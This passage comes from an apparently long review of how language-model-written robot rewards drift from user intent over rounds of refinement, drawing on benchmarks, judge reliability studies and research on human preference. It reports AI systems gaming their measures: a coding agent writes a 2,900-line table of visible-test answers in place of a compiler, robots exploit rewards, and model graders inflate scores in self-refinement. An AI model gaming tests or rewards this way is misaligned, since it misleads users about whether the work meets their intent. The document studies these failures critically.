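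It is also unclear whether the list itself causes the improvement. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with simpler recaps that used the same number of model calls. One of these recaps scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. Any careful review of the conversation before answering may help about as much.

A bad list can be worse than no list. In the same run, StateForge scored 0.156 when a model with 2 billion parameters served as the tracker, while the answering model scored 0.367 without a list in the main experiment. For a robot, the list would be another specification that a language model rewrites every round, so it could drift just as the reward code can.

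The user can also supply the recap. In 100 tasks that used live software tools, such as arranging deliveries, the partial-credit score was 0.697 when the model got the final goals directly and 0.594 when it had to recover them from a changing conversation. When the simulated user restated all of the final goals at the end, the score was 0.720. The recap did not increase the share of fully completed tasks, which was 19% in all three conditions. A simulated user also has a perfect record of its requests, while a person may forget their early requests in a session that lasts for days.

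### Does the gap keep growing?

The IntentFlux results might suggest that a specification gets steadily worse as the conversation continues. The finding of Dongre and colleagues that divergence levels off is more reassuring. Their measure, D, compares the word probabilities of a tested model with those of their reference model, GPT-4.1. They describe its development from one turn to the next as

```
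D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)
```

Here g is the systematic tendency to move closer or further away, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder that restates the goal. If g is positive at low divergence and negative at high divergence, D settles around a level at which the two tendencies balance. To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

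```
D(t+1) − D(t) ≈ a + b·D(t)
equilibrium   = −a/b

Llama 3.1 8B, no reminders:    29.202 / 1.432 ≈ 20.4
Llama 3.1 8B, with reminders:  42.927 / 2.444 ≈ 17.6
```

The figures come from the eight-turn academic writing task. Without reminders, the line predicts that a divergence of 25 will fall by 6.6 and a divergence of 15 will rise by 7.7. Reminders did not lower the equilibrium for every model, and for the larger Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 14.8 to 15.7. In a different test, with simulated shop and airline customers, reminders reduced the average divergence of all three models by 6% to 12%.

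The data show no upward trend, but they are weak evidence for a force that pulls the model back toward the goal. If D simply varied at random around a fixed average, the same method would give a slope b of about −1, because a lower value tends to follow an unusually high one. The slope for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05. With a slope of −2.444, the formula predicts widening swings around 17.6, so 17.6 is better read as a rough average than as a level where the model settles.

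The divergence D can level off despite the losses on IntentFlux, because D measures distance from another model's outputs and IntentFlux measures whether the final answer is right. A model that makes the same mistake in every turn can have a flat divergence and fail every time. It can also fail when the distance is small. A reward that keeps a withdrawn speed penalty may differ from the correct one by one line in a hundred, but the robot will still move too slowly.

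The conversations also differed in whether the user's goal changed. Dongre and colleagues kept the original goal fixed, so no part of it could become outdated. In IntentFlux, the user's goals changed, and results from the padded conversations suggest that these changes caused most of the problems. A specification may therefore stay about equally far from the user's intent while the goal is stable, and move further from it each time the user changes the goal.

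Reminders can also cause drift. Repeating the original instruction every few rounds protects requests that still hold, but it may bring back one the user has since withdrawn, such as "go slowly."

### A leftover penalty in reward code

A stale instruction in reward code can be hard to recognise, because the model may have turned one request into several changes. In the reward for the package task, the pace term is highest when the box moves at 0.4 metres per second. When the user says "go slowly", the model might lower that target and add a penalty for higher speeds. When the user takes the request back, it might undo only the first change:

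```
after "go slowly"
    + 0.05 × contact × pace         best speed: 0.2 m/s
    − 0.50 × max(0, speed − 0.2)    new penalty

after "no need to go slowly any more"
    + 0.05 × contact × pace         best speed: 0.4 m/s
    − 0.50 × max(0, speed − 0.2)    left over
```

Suppose both hands are on the box and the pace term falls to half its value at half the best speed. A push at 0.4 metres per second now earns 0.05 and loses 0.10, a net of −0.05 per step. A push at 0.2 metres per second earns 0.025 and loses nothing. The robot still does better by going slowly, even though the pace term rewards the faster push more. At the slower speed, the box takes about nine and a half of the run's ten seconds to reach the target area, so the robot will probably run out of time because it also has to walk to the box.

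The user sees a slow robot that fails to deliver, and might conclude that it needs more training or ask for more speed. If the model responds by raising the best speed to 0.6 metres per second, a push at that speed earns 0.05 and loses 0.20, so the robot has even less incentive to speed up. The model could then increase the weight on pace until it outweighs the penalty. The robot would speed up, but its behaviour would depend on the balance between a large bonus and a penalty that nobody wants any more, so a later change to either could upset it.

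Deleting the penalty can also be a mistake. Suppose that before withdrawing "go slowly," the user had asked for the box to stop softly, and the model left the code alone because the speed penalty already took care of that. Removing the penalty now would correctly withdraw "go slowly," but it would also remove the soft stop, which the user still wants. The model would need to replace the penalty with one that applies only near the target. To do so, it would have to know that both requests depended on the same line, which the formula doesn't show.

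A withdrawn request is easier to find in the other forms of specification. In a temporal-logic formula, a leftover "always keep the speed below 0.2" stands on its own line, but its effect is harsher because no other term can outweigh it. In a subtask list, the user could read that the robot is to push slowly. Even after the code is correct, a withdrawn request could still affect the policy if the system saves time by continuing to train the old policy instead of starting afresh.

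### What has been tested on robots

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a request that a user makes and then withdraws still affects a robot that has learned from the revised reward. The closest work, from October 2026, concerns plans and navigation. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) contains 99 task specifications for teams of one to three robots. Each specification has an undisturbed version and at least one with complications, such as assignments, rules or user preferences that change after the robots have started work. Its versions share the same initial scene, so researchers can compare performance with and without the change, much as in IntentFlux.

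*CIRRA* (2026) introduces CHIRP, a text-based benchmark in which a household robot receives new instructions while carrying out a plan for activities such as cooking and tidying. The robot has to fit them into the remaining steps. The paper's system integrated new instructions more accurately than existing replanning methods and repeated less work. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) addresses lost requests more directly. A robot following a route receives another task, completes it and then has to resume the original one from wherever it is.

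Explicit withdrawals appear in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), where users add, correct or retract details while an agent navigates websites. But an agent's list of remaining steps is easier to correct than a learned behaviour. The agent can skip a step if the user cancels it in time. A robot that has trained for hours with a speed penalty usually has to train again if the user withdraws the penalty.

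*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* comes closer to the measurement needed. In a task where a robot cleaned a tray with a sponge, it recorded the sponge's height and the force on the tray after users had asked for changes. Similar recordings could show whether the robot still followed an early request for light pressure after later requests about the path, or whether it still pressed lightly after the user had told it to scrub. With learned rewards, such a test would take a lot of computation, because each version would need several training runs to distinguish the effect of a stale instruction from chance.

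## Refinement toward a measure that is not the user's goal

A system can remember every request and still drift, because between the user's checks it works toward a score. The third premise of the argument is that this score agrees with the judgment the user would make. Much depends on this premise, because a user who looks only at the result of a Eureka search, which produces 16 policies in each of five rounds, sees one policy out of 80.

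### How a search trades away what the score omits

Suppose the current reward for the package task produces a careful push that delivers the box in 80% of runs. The next round produces two variants. One improves the push and raises that to 85%. The other makes the robot throw the box, which works in 95% of runs. A search that ranks rewards by success rate keeps the throw, and the next batch varies the throw further. This is drift because the user never withdrew the request for contact.

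Leaving something out of the score doesn't always have this effect. It depends on whether the omitted quality competes with the score. If both vary across a batch in a roughly bell-shaped way, keeping the best-scoring of n candidates changes the omitted quality on average by

```
expected change = r · e(n) · s
```

Here r is the correlation between the score and the omitted quality, and s is the standard deviation of the omitted quality across the batch. e(n) is how far the best of n candidates exceeds the mean on average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.42 for 8 candidates and 1.77 for 16. With r = −0.3 and 8 candidates, each round lowers the omitted quality by 0.43 standard deviations. If each new batch varies just as widely around the last winner, five rounds lower it by about 2.1. With r = +0.3, the omitted quality improves by the same amount.

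Real searches are more complicated than the formula, but it helps explain why the same search can be harmless on one task and harmful on another. A robot arm that handles a cube roughly tends to drop it, so a search for success also tends to favour careful handling. But a humanoid with ten seconds to walk to a box and move it two metres can save time by throwing it.

### Rewards that the robot exploits

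Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted how often generated rewards went wrong across 20 simulated tasks for robot hands. In a task that required opening a pair of scissors, the language model included a reward for open scissors, and the robot held them slightly open, which earned points at every step without completing the task. Of the rewards that Eureka generated, 10.4% led to exploits like this, in which the robot earned a high reward but failed the task, compared with 4.7% for URDP, a later system that tunes the numbers in a reward with a separate statistical search. Another 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's taught the robot nothing.

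Yang and colleagues report these figures as shares of all generated rewards, without a breakdown by round, so they don't show whether refinement makes exploits more or less common. The figures also include only exploits that fail the test of success. A batch of 16 would contain one or two of these on average, and Eureka's selection step should drop them because the robot fails the task. A thrown package passes the test, so it would not be counted in the 10.4%, and the selection step would not filter it out.

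Yang and colleagues propose a remedy without rounds of revision. They vary the weights of reward terms on a set of training tasks, train a policy for each combination and estimate which terms have a causal effect on success. A language model then writes rewards for a new task in a single pass, and is instructed to give zero weight to any term that has no causal path to the success score. On six new tasks, these rewards reached an average success rate of 0.85, comparable to that of systems that refine their rewards.

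Drift in the strict sense requires refinement, but even without refinement the method could widen the gap between the reward and what the user wants. For example, a term for gentle handling may not affect whether the box arrives. The model would then have to remove it under the pruning rule, just as it removes a term that misleads the robot.

### Judging the robot's behaviour from video

The Reward Design Agent, the system that Lee and colleagues built, changes the signal itself. It works as follows:

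1. A vision-language model, GPT-5, splits the instruction into subtasks. It then writes a batch of rewards with terms for the subtasks, four rewards for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid.
2. The learner trains a policy on each reward. In later rounds, training can start from the best earlier policy.
3. The system records three runs of each policy. For every subtask, the model gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains in words what the robot did.
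4. The reward with the highest average score wins the round.
5. The model may reword one subtask, the one that contributed most to unintended behaviour.
6. It writes a new batch of rewards based on the winning code, the explanations and the revised list.

The search runs for five rounds. Success affects the choice of a winner only through the subtask scores. A throw that fails three of the seven subtasks on the package list scores at most 4/7, or 0.57, even if the box lands exactly on the target. Eureka's feedback consists of numbers, so a robot that leans on the box and one that pushes it properly can look identical if their totals are similar.

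Lee and colleagues tested the system on 16 tasks. Twelve were tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up objects, rolling them and inserting a peg. The other four were for a humanoid, which had to push objects, go through a door, deliver a package or make a basketball layup. They trained on each task with three random seeds. "Alignment" in the table is an average rating of how well videos of the finished policy follow the instruction.

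| | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Hand-written rewards | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, the two automated systems did about equally well. These tasks are short, and there are few ways to insert a peg that would pass the test but displease the user. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often but followed the instruction much less closely. The small difference in success may be due to chance, or it may arise because proper handling makes the task harder.

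The package task is the clearest example of success rate missing part of what the user wanted. The Reward Design Agent reached a success rate of 1.0 early on, but alignment was only 0.30 because the humanoid leaned its torso against the box. Alignment then rose to 0.68. (The text and a figure caption differ on whether full success came after the first or second round, and whether 0.68 belongs to the fourth or fifth.) Eureka's result had an alignment of 0.28. A search that ranked rewards by success would not have favored a robot that used its hands once every run succeeded.

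To find out what made the difference, Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results over two tasks, the package and the charger:

| | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| + start from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| + video analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| + subtasks (the full system) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Video analysis accounts for most of the gain. But part of the rise in alignment probably reflects task success rather than manner, because Eureka did not solve the charger task and a robot that never plugs in the charger can't get a high rating. The comparison also doesn't separate the two uses of the video analysis, explaining failures to the model that revises the code and picking the winner of each round.

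In another test, generating eight rewards per round instead of one raised alignment from 0.46 to 0.84. This fits the formula above. A larger batch strengthens selection, which helps if the signal is close to what the user wants and does more damage if it isn't.

### How far to trust a model as the judge

GPT-4.1, rather than a person, rated alignment in these experiments, giving each of five videos per policy four ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one inside their system to reduce bias. But their system had spent five rounds selecting for behavior that one vision-language model judged to follow the instruction, and the test then used another model to judge nearly the same thing, whereas Eureka had selected for success. Some of the difference in alignment may therefore reflect biases shared by such models. These biases are unlikely to explain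 the whole difference, because a thrown package plainly violates an instruction to push.

The scale is also unclear. According to the paper, the ratings were divided by 5, so the lowest possible value is 0.2, but hand-written rewards have an alignment of 0.08 on the package task. The final 0.68 corresponds to 3.4 out of 5 under the stated calculation, or about 3.7 if Lee and colleagues instead rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Both lie between "partially correct" and "mostly correct" in the instructions to the rater, so even the improved policy fell short of what the user had asked for.

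An older experiment with essays shows that a model's revisions can raise the grades a similar model gives without raising human grades. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one copy of GPT-3.5 grade a college application essay and another copy rewrite it, for five rounds. People with a background in the humanities graded the essays with the same rubric. The model's grades rose, while the human grades levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

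A third copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its grades stayed close to the human ones. The inflated grades therefore came from the repeated exchange, not simply from using a model as the judge. When Pan and colleagues let the writer and the judge see different amounts of the history, the gap between the model's grades and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 inflated its grades less. Both models are old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems, but the experiment gives a reason to check whether the writer and the judge share context.

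In the Reward Design Agent, the reward writer and the judge share much of their context. GPT-5 fills both roles, and as the judge it receives the reward code and the value of each term along with images from the videos. It is instructed to use those values as evidence of success. If the code gives a high contact score to hands that hover behind the box, the judge receives false evidence of contact. GPT-4.1 rates the final policies from the instruction and the video alone, which is closer to the third copy in the essay experiment, but its ratings come too late to influence the search.

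The judge can also miss events between images. Twenty images from a ten-second run are about half a second apart, so a bump against the wall could easily fall between two of them.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of reward-writing systems by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of Edinburgh, gives some direct evidence of how accurate such judges are. Two of the researchers rated how fully the robot completed its task in 257 video clips, and Claude Opus 5, a recent model, also rated clips. On weak policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark's own score as the human ones. On strong policies, the model was off by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people by about 0.23. The model was therefore least reliable on the kind of policies a search has to choose between in its later stages, when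 it needs the most precise judgement.

The same comparison shows that a visual judge can still guide a search well. The researchers made a few simple changes to the Reward DesignAgent, such as keeping the policy from the point in training when its reward peaked. Across 21 tasks, the improved version outranked five of the six published systems in the comparison on benchmark scores, even though it had no access to them during the search.

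### A system that rewrites its own subtasks

The Reward Design Agent revises the list of subtasks as well as the code, so it may be replacing the instruction rather than interpreting it. In Lee and colleagues' worked example for the package task, the short form of the instruction includes "maintain contact" but doesn't mention hands. The first list of subtasks requires the robot to place both hands on the rear face of the box. If the model worked from the short form, it added this requirement. However, a longer version of the instruction in the appendix already specifies both hands, as does a sample instruction in the description of the algorithm.

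The first list is not drift in either case, because refinement had not begun. Using both hands is also a sensible reading, since people normally push large boxes that way. But a user who only wanted the box to stay in contact with the robot might have been content with the robot using its torso, and would then go through five rounds of training to correct something that did not bother them.

The revision is harder to classify. After watching the robot lean on the box, the model changed the third subtask to require both palms flat on the rear face, with continuous contact from both hands. This one revision made three changes:

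- "Continuous" restored the lasting contact that the first list had dropped. This is a repair.
- "Palms flat" appears in none of the instructions. If the user had no preference, the model filled a blank in their intent. If they wanted the robot to hold the box by its edges, the change is drift.
- The word "smoothly" disappeared from the sixth subtask. The model's instructions allowed it to change only one subtask, and the longer instruction explicitly asks for smooth movement.

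The missing word may have had no effect, because the sixth subtask still required the robot to adjust its force. Whether the omission counts as drift depends on how the robot moved afterwards. But the model writes the next rewards from the revised list, so an accidental edit can affect the robot.

The revised code also shows how a correction can introduce a new proxy. In simplified form, it scores each hand by its distance from the centre of the rear face, takes the lower of the two scores and multiplies the reward for moving the box by it:

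```
hand score       = exp(−5 × distance from the centre, in metres)
both hands       = min(left hand score, right hand score)
reward for push  = forward movement × both hands
```

Taking the minimum of the two hands' scores is a good way to require both hands. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the minimum is 0.1, so the robot earns little for pushing with one hand. It also earns almost nothing for the box's progress while the box is in flight, because neither hand is near the box.

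However, the code measures each hand's distance from the same point. If the robot places its hands 40 cm apart, each is 20 cm from the centre and scores exp(−1), or 0.37. If it puts both hands at the centre, each scores close to 1. The robot scores nearly three times as much for the same push with its hands together, although most people would spread their hands to steady a box 80 cm wide. A judge who only checks that both hands are on the box would give full marks to either placement.

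### The same problem in software

Software offers a way to measure the gap between a score and the goal without asking anyone for a rating. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs on their own, 30 large programming tasks. The agents received a full written specification and a set of tests for individual features, such as sorting or filtering in a database. A second, hidden set of tests combined those features as a real user would. The specification covered everything in the hidden tests, so a program that met it would pass both sets. The measure is

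```
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed
```

All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests with each of three search strategies. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table that stored the answers to the visible tests.

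A gap may come from an agent's lack of skill rather than from gaming the tests. Making features work together is harder than making each one work alone, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if skill were the cause. The cause matters little for the third premise, because once nearly every program passes the visible tests, the test scores can't be used to identify which program the user would prefer.

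The strategy that produced the largest gap differed between agents. For Codex, it was keeping the best-scoring version, while for OpenCode it was exploring several branches. Another strategy continued from the latest version. When the agents had more steps, the typical gap persisted, and the gaps in the worst tenth of runs often grew. Larger programs also had larger gaps, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. If robot goals behave similarly, a single push should be safer than a long job with many conditions that have to hold together.

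### Whether successive versions approach the designer's reward

One might expect each version of a reward to come closer to some correct reward. To test this, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares the best reward from each round with the hand-written reward that comes with the benchmark, which the language model never received. It uses a distance called EPIC, which first removes differences that don't affect which policies are best and then compares how the two rewards score the same movements:

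```
distance = √( (1 − correlation) / 2 )
```

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the rewards from Eureka, the Reward Design Agent and a third system, CARD, were about 0.2 from the hand-written reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. Random rewards were 0.65 away. The systems' rewards were therefore close to the hand-written one from the start, but over five rounds the average distance rose slightly for every system, by at most 0.06. Among 40 combinations of system and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On four simpler movement tasks, the rewards from Eureka and the Reward Design Agent moved away from the hand-written reward by 0.06 and 0.08, while CARD's moved closer by 0.10, mainly on two tasks where its first rewards had been poor.

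This comparison doesn't measure drift, because the hand-written reward is itself a proxy, and a version that moves away from it may serve the user better. A reward's distance from the hand-written one also had almost no relation to how well the resulting policy scored. The comparison used movements from competent policies, so it can't show how the rewards would score a robot that throws the box, and those scores could differ completely even if the rewards score every careful push the same.

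The result suggests that the first version settles most of the specification. According to the paper, later rounds bring diminishing returns because they mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. If so, a condition missing from the first reward is unlikely to be added later unless the feedback specifically points out that it is missing.

The same researchers rated how natural the robots' behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 70 of 73 ratings were at the bottom of the scale. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine to be unnatural. The researchers then wrote scripts that earned a comparable reward by making the robot hop backwards or rock in place. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but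 at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. It scored poorly on that benchmark's separate measure of human preference, which the search did not use.

These ratings come from only two people, who both wrote the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness than about whether the robot had completed the task. Still, few people would dispute their verdict on the 3,000-newton force. None of the systems, including those that judged videos, was consistently both successful and natural on the humanoid and care tasks. Results were good on the package task, but its instruction described in some detail how to push. A visual judge compares the robot with the text, and task descriptions often leave out how the robot should move.

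### When refinement repairs a goal and when it causes drift

Refinement often improves a poor first version. In one experiment, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gave Eureka 16 attempts, either in a single batch without feedback or spread over several rounds. On three of ten tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), the single batch did worst and additional rounds helped. The number of rounds made no difference on six of the other tasks, or on the seventh after accounting for chance variation.

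In the charger task, for example, the robot at first hovered in front of the socket. Lee and colleagues describe a revision that added a reward for the last centimetre of movement, and their system was the only one to solve the task. A user watching the first version would also have complained about the hovering, so the signal led to a repair that the user would have wanted.

Refinement is therefore likely to be a repair while the robot is failing at something the signal measures. A humanoid that falls over before it reaches the box satisfies neither the success test nor the user, and almost any revision that gets it to the box improves the result by both standards. Refinement is also fairly safe on short tasks with few acceptable methods, as Eureka's alignment of 0.87 on the tabletop suggests.

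The risk of drift grows once the robot does well on the signal but not yet on everything the user wants. Further rounds then gain little from meeting the unmeasured conditions and may find a faster method that violates them. The risk is greater if careful work is slower or less stable, if each round tries many candidates, and if the instruction doesn't describe how the task should be done. Video analysis lowers the risk for conditions that the text mentions and a camera can show, such as pushing with the hands. It helps much less with the force on a patient's arm or with glassware that the user forgot to mention.

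This also suggests that a user's attention is most useful when the success rate first reaches its maximum, which on the package task happened in the first or second round. A user who watched the video then would have seen the humanoid leaning on the box and could have said whether they minded, before the system trained for several more rounds on its own answer to that question.

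## What users can judge, and goals that change while they watch

A user who watches the first fully successful policy can object to the humanoid leaning on the box only if the video shows it and they know they don't want it. The last two premises of the argument rely on both conditions being met. Some of the best evidence on whether people can see when a policy departs from what they meant comes from participants who should have found this easy.

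### Experts and a four-number reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward for a very small simulated world. More than half were doctoral students. The world is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, an agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step, and it is hungry again after any step on which it doesn't eat. The goal was to keep it from being hungry for as many steps as possible. The whole reward consisted of four numbers:

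```
[ hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither ]
```

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] expresses the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants adjusted the reward values to guide the agent. They also chose the algorithm and its settings, and could train several agents. Food and water were in new corners each time.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward. 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners, which means 53% of these experts submitted a reward that did not encode the task.

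One participant submitted the reward [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which makes it better for the agent to stay at the water and keep drinking than to go for food, even though the participant had explained this problem to the experimenter. Staying earns about 0.5 points per step. Opposite corners of this participant's grid were up to nine steps apart. On a good trip at that distance, the agent earns 4.5 points on the nine steps to the food and 10 points over about ten steps of eating, then loses 0.45 points on the nine thirsty steps back. That also averages about 0.5 points per step, but on about 61% of trips the agent becomes thirsty before it reaches the food, so trips earn less on average than staying. If the corners were only three steps apart, a good trip would earn about 0.7 points per step and would be worth making.

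A third of the possible layouts had food and water in opposite corners, and each training run used only one layout. A participant who trained a single agent on their final reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of missing the layouts most likely to expose a fault. Most participants (83%) also set the reward values by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how points add up over time. The experiment involved only hand-written rewards, and language models may make that mistake less often. But a user who judges a model's reward still relies on a handful of training runs, as these participants did.

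Many participants also fitted their reward to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had tried another reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the agent avoided hunger for an average of 28 of the 200 steps during training with the discarded reward, compared with 0.2 with the submitted one. The 68% probably exaggerates how badly people chose, because a discarded reward only had to do better with one of the three algorithms, and the test didn't take into account the algorithm and settings the person had picked for the final reward.

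Among 5,196 rewards for the same world, the ranking under a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no relation to the ranking under 0.8 (a correlation of 0.07). A user who approves a video is therefore approving the reward and the learner together. If the system later trains for longer or switches algorithms, the same reward code may produce behaviour the user has never seen.

### Rewards for driving

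Researchers design the rewards they publish in much the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars that learn by reinforcement. All eight author teams that described how they designed their reward had tuned it by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

Knox and colleagues then compared the total reward for two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards for which they could do the calculation preferred the crash. They also worked out how much risk each reward accepts. If G is the total reward for a drive, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when the share of successful drives is

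```
p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(crash))
```

For example, if arriving scores 100, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, p is 50/150, so the car should set off even if almost two in three drives end in a crash. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, by a rough estimate, a car should still set off if it crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 or 17.

One of the rewards was for a racing game, where this matters less. A designer could also argue that a heavy penalty for crashing may teach a car never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can keep the penalty low early in training and raise it later, so the goal itself doesn't need the low value.

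Most of these rewards came from teams that had watched their cars and found the driving satisfactory. Watching probably helped, since Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes and suspect that designers had noticed and removed them. But a policy can drive acceptably even if its reward penalizes crashes far too little. Similarly, if no glass breaks in the videos, the user can't tell whether the reward favors breaking a glass to deliver the package faster.

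### What a few videos leave out

A fault that occurs in only some runs is easy to miss. If it occurs with probability p, the chance that n randomly chosen videos all miss it is

```
(1 − p)ⁿ
```

Lee and colleagues' system records three runs of each policy. With three videos, a user has a 73% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one run in ten. They would need 29 videos for a 95% chance of seeing it. Even five flawless videos are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fault in up to 45% of runs. The evidence doesn't build up over the rounds either, because each revision produces a new policy that the earlier videos don't show.

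More videos don't help with conditions that a camera can't capture. The In-Context Preference Learning trial left out one task because people could not judge it from video.

A user's judgment also depends on what they compare a video with. If they choose among six candidates that all share a fault, the fault doesn't affect their choice. If they compare each version only with the previous one, they can miss slow change. A user who notices only changes of at least 15% would miss all ten of the 10% speed increases considered earlier. If they compared every version with the first, they would notice after the second increase, when the difference reached 21%.

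The fourth premise is therefore fairly safe for glaring faults that appear in most runs, but it fails for rare faults, faults that happen not to show up with a particular learner, and changes that are small in each round.

### Standards that form while people grade

Even a user who could see everything might not know in advance what to object to. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine software practitioners deciding what counts as a good output from a language model. The model extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. An assistant called EvalGen suggested criteria, such as that every extracted entity should be a proper noun, which participants could edit. Participants then graded outputs as good or bad, so that EvalGen could choose automatic checks that agreed with their grades.

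Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading kept changing their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. Two of them, for instance, first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike" and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

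A user who sees the robot's package bump against the wall and adds "stop softly" has probably discovered a condition they held all along, and the revised goal can come closer to their intent. But if one of the robot's hands slips off the box in most of the videos, the user may relax "keep both hands on it" to "keep both hands on it most of the time". The robot then comes closer to meeting the goal because the user has lowered the standard. That could be a sensible correction of a rule that was too strict, or the user may have got used to the fault.

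Grades can also reflect an opinion the person no longer holds. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. In a refinement session, the model would treat such a grade as a current preference.

It is unclear whether users' criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they do, because the changes depended on which outputs people saw, so a new model or prompt could change the criteria again. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more students' work. But their nine participants had one session and a task that was not their own. A person who moves fragile packages every week may have much firmer standards.

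### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists have argued for decades that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the evidence, including an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players considered two bets:

| | Chance to win | Chance to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12: win 12 chips | 1 in 12: lose 24 chips |
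| Long shot | 2 in 12: win 79 chips | 10 in 12: lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players first chose one, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. About half chose the safe bet, but 87% of those players priced the long shot higher. The usual explanation is that people focus on the amount of money at stake when they name a price and on the odds when they choose.

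Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals, for example by raising the stakes and clarifying the instructions. According to Slovic, they succeeded only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. If what people want from robots also depends on how they are asked, a user who picks between two videos might end up with a different goal than if they had set a target speed, because a number draws attention to speed and a video to how the whole movement looks.

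This evidence is limited because the bets were equally good on average, so players had little reason to prefer either. A user may be just as undecided about palms and forearms, and the form of the question could determine their answer. But a user is unlikely to stop caring about broken glasses because a system asks for a number instead of a choice.

### Noticing a departure without saying so

The argument also assumes that people object when they get something they did not choose. Experiments on "choice blindness" cast doubt on this. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first one, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces 15 times and explained their choices. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the picture they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected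 after the experiment. Some people justified their "choice" with features that only the rejected face had.

Recent evidence suggests that people notice more of these swaps than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested 64 people on a computer. In eight of 30 trials, participants saw, for five seconds, the picture they had not chosen and then had to explain why they had picked it. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, widened after the swaps whether or not they mentioned them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice a swap without saying so. Pupil size is an indirect measure, and in the first experiment only 11 participants had usable data on unreported swaps, so some swaps may still have gone unnoticed.

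Under either explanation, the next version contains no correction, but the remedies differ. A clearer video helps a user who has missed something. A user who has noticed that the robot uses its forearms may assume that they pressed the wrong button or that the robot can't use its palms, and needs to be asked directly.

Receiving the wrong option may also change what people like. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which people's preference for the swapped-in option rose within seconds. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which people made an essentially random choice but believed it reflected their own taste. They then rated the chosen option more highly, but not if they believed a computer had chosen it. A user who thinks a new version came from their own comment may therefore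 like it better for that reason alone.

### When the system's proposals shape the goal

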